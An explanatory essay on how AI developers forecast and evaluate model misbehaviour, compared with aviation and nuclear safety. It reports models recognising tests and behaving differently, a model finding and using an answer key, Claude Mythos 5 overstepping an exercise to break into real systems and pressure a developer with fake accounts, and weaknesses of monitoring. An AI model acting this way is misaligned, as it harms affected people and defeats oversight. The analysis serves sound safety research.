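Over three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are nearly a hundred times more common than others, so simply repeating the old rates would probably give a high correlation too.

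### Changed users or an imperfect test

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The old rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

Such an error could have two causes. GPT-5.4's users might have had different conversations from GPT-5.2's users, or the simulation might have differed from the real service. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations after release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

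actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay ÷ forecast)

The first ratio compares the same model's behaviour on the same users' conversations in two environments, so it measures the imperfections of the simulation. The second compares two sets of conversations in the same simulation, so it measures the effect of changes in users. If these effects partly cancel, a forecast may be accurate by luck.

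Changes in the conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 for any behaviour, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the real service, and say they have since fixed this. GS Yuasa's nail test of the 787 battery had a similar fault, because the battery lacked the ground wire it would have on the aircraft. But OpenAI could find its discrepancy by comparing thousands of answers, without waiting for an accident.

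The finding that a change in users has a small effect applies to models released a few months apart for similar purposes. A model that can do something new may attract users whose requests do not appear in any earlier conversation.

Simulation is harder when a model works as an agent, for example by editing files and sending requests to other computers. Developers can't let an untested model act on live systems, since it might cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the responses of those systems. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulator a copy of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A separate model then judged which sessions were real. It picked the simulated session 49.5 percent of the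 time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulator had none of these resources. The result is encouraging, although the judge was built on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect differences that it missed.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the private conversations. Outsiders could therefore make rough checks of a company's forecasts, at least for ordinary chat.

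### How far one model's record applies to the next

Regulators can apply an old airliner's record to a new one because airliner designs change little from one model to the next. AI developers release new models every few months, and they can't identify an unchanged part that produces a particular behaviour. The table gives the rates OpenAI measured in real use.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
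|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69 | 53 | 89 | 110 |
| Harassment | 32 | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Hate | 11 | 38 | 18 | 39 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35 | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Most of these rates stayed within a factor of two from one model to the next, but the rate for hate more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. An earlier model's record is therefore a reasonable guide to roughly how often a new model will misbehave in common ways. It is much too imprecise to show that the new model meets a strict limit, because a safety case would not hold if the failure rate could triple for unexplained reasons.

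Even a single model's past behaviour may not predict its later behaviour. Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for a typical kind of misbehaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation did not come only from users. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations might improve their forecasts.

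An old model's record also can't give the rate of a behaviour that the model never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, they found the behaviour, so replaying conversations could have warned OpenAI. But this is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew it was there.

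### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about one in 35,000 answers. They sampled about 700,000 conversations after release and found none. The threshold rests on the assumption that they would notice in their audit any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour occurring once in 35,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, so it would be unlikely to appear fewer than ten times by chance.

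A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers. To rule out one that occurs once in a billion, the same method would need about 20 billion conversations. A popular service may handle that many in days or weeks, but simulating them all before release would take about as much computing power as running the service. The comparison with airliners is loose, because their limit applies to each flight hour and only to catastrophes, whereas most of the misbehaviour in this study would do limited harm. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, to use the researchers' example, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. Developers therefore need other evidence to judge catastrophic risk.

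Searching more records helps only if the search includes those that contain failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records from security tests, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems. The tests should have had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The scan missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and investigators later found a fourth case there. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no more cases as serious. Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that somebody notice every failure is hard to meet when people can read only a tiny fraction of the records.

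### When the system under test recognises the test

Unlike a fatigue crack, which grows the same way whether or not engineers are watching, an AI model may infer from a prompt that it is probably being tested and then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the style of the questions that it was taking a web-research test. The model then identified the test, found the answer key and used it.

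Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Tests of safety and conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
| The model's written reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The written reasoning considers how people oversee or grade the model | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

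In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which strongly supports the method. The first row shows only that the model can recognise a test when someone asks. The second row probably undercounts, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test. The research found them in about 26 percent of the problems in one coding test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations.

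Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning.

More testing of the same kind won't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2 percent of situations, whether or not they look like tests. A second model misbehaves in 4 percent of situations that don't look like tests, and never in those that do. If half of an evaluator's prompts look like tests, both models will score about 2 percent, however many prompts the evaluator uses. In real use, where few prompts look like tests, the second model will misbehave almost twice as often as the first. Evaluators can detect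 this difference only by comparing each model's rate of misbehaviour on prompts that look like tests with its rate on prompts that don't.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer's limit for real use is 10 percent. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25 percent, well over the limit.

The latest models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many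 of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96 percent of the time. Of 1,000 tests without a failure, only about 40 would then provide evidence about its behaviour at other times. By the 3/T rule, the upper limit on its failure rate at those times would be 7.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The real loss of evidence is probably smaller, because considering the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but we can't tell how much smaller from the 96 percent figure.

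Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the effect. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that investigators examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated tests of its conduct. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to adjust the other test results. No adjustment would be needed if a model behaved the same even when it knew it was being tested, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its published principles.

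### When a model wrongly assumes that people are simulated

A model can also do real harm because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

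In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model appeared to believe that nothing was real. That seems right, because a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in use.

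Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Test results alone can't settle the disagreement, since either would improve scores.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Replayed conversations are real, but they rarely contain the unusual situations in which a model might do serious harm, so evaluators also use invented scenarios. In an automated audit, one AI model tests another by simulating its user and surroundings. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to make these scenarios more convincing.

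In the first, the auditing model drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. To test this method, the researchers showed a copy of that model one audit and one real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

| Model under test | Audit picked as more realistic, standard method | With criticism and redrafting |
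|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The second method runs the model inside the software that programmers normally use with it, so its instructions and tools match those in real use. In coding scenarios, this raised the rate from 9 to 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2 to 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Using both methods together worked better than using either alone, but the models could still usually tell an audit from real use.

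More realistic audits also changed which misbehaviour appeared. GPT-5.5 behaved better in them. Much of its misbehaviour in the standard audits was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios seldom provoked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse, because it often refused when the harm in a standard audit was explicit but went along with harm that appeared gradually within routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so evaluators can't correct for this by assuming that every result is too favourable.

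As the auditing model made its scenarios more realistic, it also drifted away from the behaviour it was supposed to test, most of all with GPT-5.5. When the researchers instead used a similar amount of computing power for longer audits, they found more misbehaviour, but in less realistic scenarios. Evaluators therefore face a trade-off, as engine testers do with standard bird strikes. Longer audits are better for discovering what a model might do, while realistic ones are better for judging whether it would do so in use.

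## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: judging catastrophic risk without a record of catastrophes

OpenAI could check its forecasts about models inventing facts and lying about tools against what the models did after release. Developers cannot check forecasts of catastrophe this way, because the catastrophes that worry AI researchers most have never happened. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem with core melts in 1975, but they had failure records for valves, pumps and generators. AI developers have to argue mostly from how their models behave in tests and ordinary use.

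Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes such an argument at length. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

That was worse than its earlier ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

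Experience could hardly confirm either rating. Suppose "low" means a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. By the 3/T rule, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to support that figure, but developers replace their models every few months.

### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor safety research or operating outside the company's control. It then judged different kinds of misalignment separately.

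| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The company had four main reasons for thinking that its models did not have hidden, severe misalignment across most situations:

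- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, had shown none.
- When researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, its bad behaviour was easy to notice.
- A model was unlikely to acquire such aims during training without showing signs of them there.
- Tests of the models' conduct had found no such aims.

The argument from earlier models is fairly weak, because OpenAI's rates of misbehaviour changed so much from one model to the next. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Anthropic also became less sure that misaligned models would be easy to notice.

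Much of this evidence depends on another Anthropic claim, that its models probably cannot undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If a model could do that, investigators would expect a clean record whether or not it was misaligned. One false assumption could therefore invalidate several lines of evidence at once, much as a common-cause failure disables several backup parts.

Monitoring has the same weakness. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. If a plan takes ten attempts and monitoring has an independent 50 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that monitoring cannot detect this kind of activity at all, the chance of missing all ten rises to about 5 percent, roughly fifty times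 higher.

The list of eight pathways may also be incomplete. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that bad aims could spread between copies of a model while people are using it. Its author considers this quite unlikely with current models, but still the most plausible way for them to become consistently hostile. Tests on a newly trained model would not reveal a problem that starts later.

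Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It says, for example, that models may be better at covert action and may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training.

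It makes sense to give capability the most weight. A model's aims matter much less if it can't carry out a long and difficult plan, and testers can measure its abilities more directly than its aims. Boeing relied on a similar limit when it enclosed the 787's batteries, since eight cells hold a limited amount of energy. That limit is fixed, but new AI models are usually more capable than old ones. Developers therefore have to make the argument from limited capability again for each model, and at some point it will stop working.

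That point may be near in some areas. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence about misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They had read an internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

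The doubt about detection matters even if the conclusion is right. Suppose a reader starts out 80 percent sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would give the answer "low" 95 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 60 percent of the time if it were high. After reading that the answer is "low", the reader should have odds of

4 × 0.95/0.60 ≈ 6.3

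or about 86 percent confidence, which is hardly more than before. If the methods missed a high risk only 5 percent of the time, the reader's confidence would rise to nearly 99 percent.

METR's agreement is also not an independent check of the facts. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Still, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic in May, finding that the evidence did not adequately support a conclusion about automated research in the company's *Risk Report* of February 2026. Anthropic planned to revise the text.

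In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to audit such claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test simply because its training taught it to do well on that test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what good methods would look like. For now, working out those methods seems a better use of outside reviewers than certifying a safety level that nobody knows how to measure.

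### Safety cases and how much to trust them

Anthropic's argument is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. The format suits AI because it does not prescribe a particular test and reviewers can see which assumptions each conclusion depends on. A good safety case should expose unstated assumptions, such as Boeing's that a battery fault would stay in one cell.

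Assessors can estimate their confidence in each claim and combine the results, which can show that a long argument is quite weak even if every step looks strong. Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and assessors are 95 percent sure of each. If their doubts are independent, they should be about 77 percent (0.95⁵) sure of the whole case. If they don't know how the doubts are related, they can add the five 5 percent doubts, which puts the chance that at least one claim is false at no more than 25 percent.

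The 95 percent figure is hard to arrive at. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on an argument that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to estimate, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. Assessors can also search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. This is probably more useful than a precise percentage, but assessors can't know how many defeaters they have missed.

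A safety case can also end up confirming what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had failed to deal with the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. An AI company's staff have commercial reasons to believe their models are safe and much less experience to correct that belief, so it matters a great deal who reviews the argument.

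### Three attempts to borrow from engineering

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose replacing part of this judgement with measurement, using a certificate modelled on those in aviation. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then estimate whether the system meets that limit, without seeing inside the model.

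For example, testers might take a picture that a car's braking system recognises correctly and make many slightly altered copies. They record the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer for each copy. They then fit a normal distribution to these scores and use it to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause a mistake. They repeat this for other pictures and average the results.

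The curve lets testers estimate the rate of failures they have never seen, but only if it has the right shape far beyond the data. If a mistake requires a score six standard deviations above the average, its probability is about one in a billion under a normal distribution, but about one in 38,000 under Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails. With a few hundred samples, testers might well not notice which curve they had. Levy and Perl include a check for this, but acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, for instance when a language model reads text with random typing errors.

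The averaging step has its own limit. To bound the error in an average, the method uses a general result called Hoeffding's inequality. For 95 percent confidence that the true average is no more than t above the measured one, the number of inputs needed is

n = ln 20/(2t²) ≈ 1.5/t²

A margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 inputs, which is practical, but a margin of one in a billion would take 1.5 × 10¹⁸, far more than the three billion failure-free trials the 3/T rule would require.

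On small networks of about 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent and took minutes instead of hours. The method is a reasonable way to measure errors from ordinary variation in a narrow system. However, the certificate covers only the kinds of variation that somebody specified, and it excludes deliberate attacks. It probably would not cover a hidden aim that appears in an unusual situation.

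In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents and scored them on a broader set of properties, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

An agent's consistency can differ from its success rate. By one measure, its consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is its probability of success. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, one that succeeds half the time scores zero, and one that always fails scores a perfect 1. Consistency is useful because people can plan around a failure they expect, but it isn't enough by itself.

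The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the result is. Breaking a rule in 1 percent of tasks with the worst severity lowers the score by 0.01, the same as breaking one in 4 percent of tasks with the mildest. Few companies would consider one deleted database equivalent to four trivial lapses. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall score. Their tests inject faults such as failed tools and reworded instructions, which may reveal unexpected failures, but the safety measures check rules written in advance. The study does not try to assess attacks or whether a model has good values.

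Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, come closest to dealing with unknown failures, because they cover what happens after release. They recommend essentially the same recursive practice that made airliners safer. They also argue that evidence expires when the model, its tools or its sources of information change. Most service records could not satisfy this rule, but it is sensible for software that changes every few weeks.

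They also recommend restricting an agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted account on a computer network. These restrictions can limit the damage from a failure nobody foresaw. The cycle of reporting and repair, by contrast, reveals a new kind of failure only after it has happened at least once. That is acceptable when the failure is a deleted file, but not when it leaves nobody able to make the repair.

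### When the first serious failure cannot be undone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that people will not be able to learn from a failure to align a dangerously capable AI, because the failure would kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that they would therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try". He and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

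Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can run many experiments on weaker models and learn from them. They worry about the step from an AI that could not overpower humanity to one that could, because the stronger AI will have abilities and options that no earlier one had. If a method of control works only while the AI is weak, nobody will find out until it is too late. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair in flight.

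This is the problem of relevance, but with no second attempt. Several cases partly support the argument. Tests on monkeys gave little warning about TGN1412, and the long record of older 737s gave none about MCAS. But in those cases investigators could learn from survivors or flight recorders, and later patients and passengers benefited.

The argument also assumes that the change is abrupt enough for weaker models not to show the relevant fault. Suppose a fault has a one in five chance of appearing in each generation of models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Over five such generations, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If the fault appears only in models strong enough to cause one, the chance of seeing it in weaker models is zero, however many generations there are. Finally, the argument assumes that people could not recover from one such failure, whatever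 other defences they had.

### Can smaller failures teach enough?

OpenAI rejects the first premise. Its *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) describes progress towards human-level AI as a continuous series of systems, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This is the main case for iterative deployment, in which developers release increasingly capable models and correct problems as they appear.

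Events in 2026 give it some support, because people learned from incidents that fell short of catastrophe. Anthropic tightened its practices after its models broke into real systems during security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute no longer routinely leaves internet access on in its security tests.

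But Anthropic had already described both faults in documents about earlier models, and knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents. Similarly, knowing about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Learning from small failures works only if people correct the faults before the next model can do more harm.

Good behaviour in today's models also does not establish how later models will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Both views can be right if the hardest problems appear only in more capable models.

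Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of agent reliability, make a broader reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, because organisations need time to adapt and will demand evidence of reliability before giving a system important work. Bad behaviour would therefore usually show up in less important jobs first. They also favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences and ability to recover, for example by improving cybersecurity, rather than relying on every model to be safe.

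Resilience is the stronger part of this reply because it does not require predicting how a model will fail. A well-protected power grid is harder to attack whether the attacker is a person, a misused model or a misaligned one. Resilience would not help much against an AI that could overcome all such defences. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, and no existing test can settle the disagreement.

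The expectation that organisations will wait for evidence looks less secure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists among Anthropic's lapses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. If a company that writes long reports on these dangers can let this happen, others probably will too.

Gradual release also covers less of the risk than it does with a new drug. Anthropic judged catastrophic harm to be less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. Giving a model to a few customers first does not reduce a danger that begins when the developer's own staff start using it. Staged exposure would have to begin with internal use, under limited permissions that the company extends only as evidence accumulates.

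### Nineteen incidents and no flight recorder

Lesser failures can provide lessons only if people outside the company hear about them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Discloses Four More Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Two weeks earlier, METR's president, Chris Painter, had testified about such incidents to a US Senate subcommittee and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

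Publishing 19 cases is better than publishing none, because other developers can look for the same faults in their own models. But the cases do not give a failure rate. Pan and colleagues point out that stories about AI incidents usually lack a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents attempted. The cluster in May and June might mean that the agents became more dangerous, that people used them more, or that OpenAI looked harder for incidents.

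Choosing the denominator is also difficult. The four break-ins Anthropic found come to one in 120 million of all the records it searched, but a break-in may have been impossible in most of those records. The three it found in its original, narrower scan come to one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times higher. Neither rate measures how often a model would break in during ordinary use.

Aviation investigators start with much more.

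| | Airliner accidents | AI incidents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Operators must tell the authorities immediately | Varies, and can take months |
| Main evidence | Wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance files | Logs that the developer holds |
| Exposure | Flights and hours are well known | Developers rarely publish comparable figures |
| Findings | An official investigator publishes them | The developer usually decides what to publish |

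An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, for example, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia Plots AI Crackdown After OpenAI's Medicare Breach* (2026). Sometimes the developer doesn't know either, whereas an airline would soon notice the loss of an aircraft. Anthropic says that one of its four break-ins happened in January and that it found out only in August, while gathering records to share with METR.

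AI investigators can often rerun the same model thousands of times in a copy of the same situation, whereas air investigators can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft and crew. The logs may also include the model's written reasoning, though this is not always a reliable account of why it acted. If outsiders could get this material promptly, they might learn more from a minor AI incident than air investigators learn from a minor fault.

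Outside reviewers are gaining more access to AI developers. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), editor of a Japanese news site, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic has no veto over the METR staff's risk analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Comparing companies in this way could help lessons from one developer reach the others.

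Even so, METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster, which may be a good reason, since faster competitors could increase the danger. But outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret. An airline engineer, by contrast, can usually read the accident report and check whether the next aircraft has the same part.
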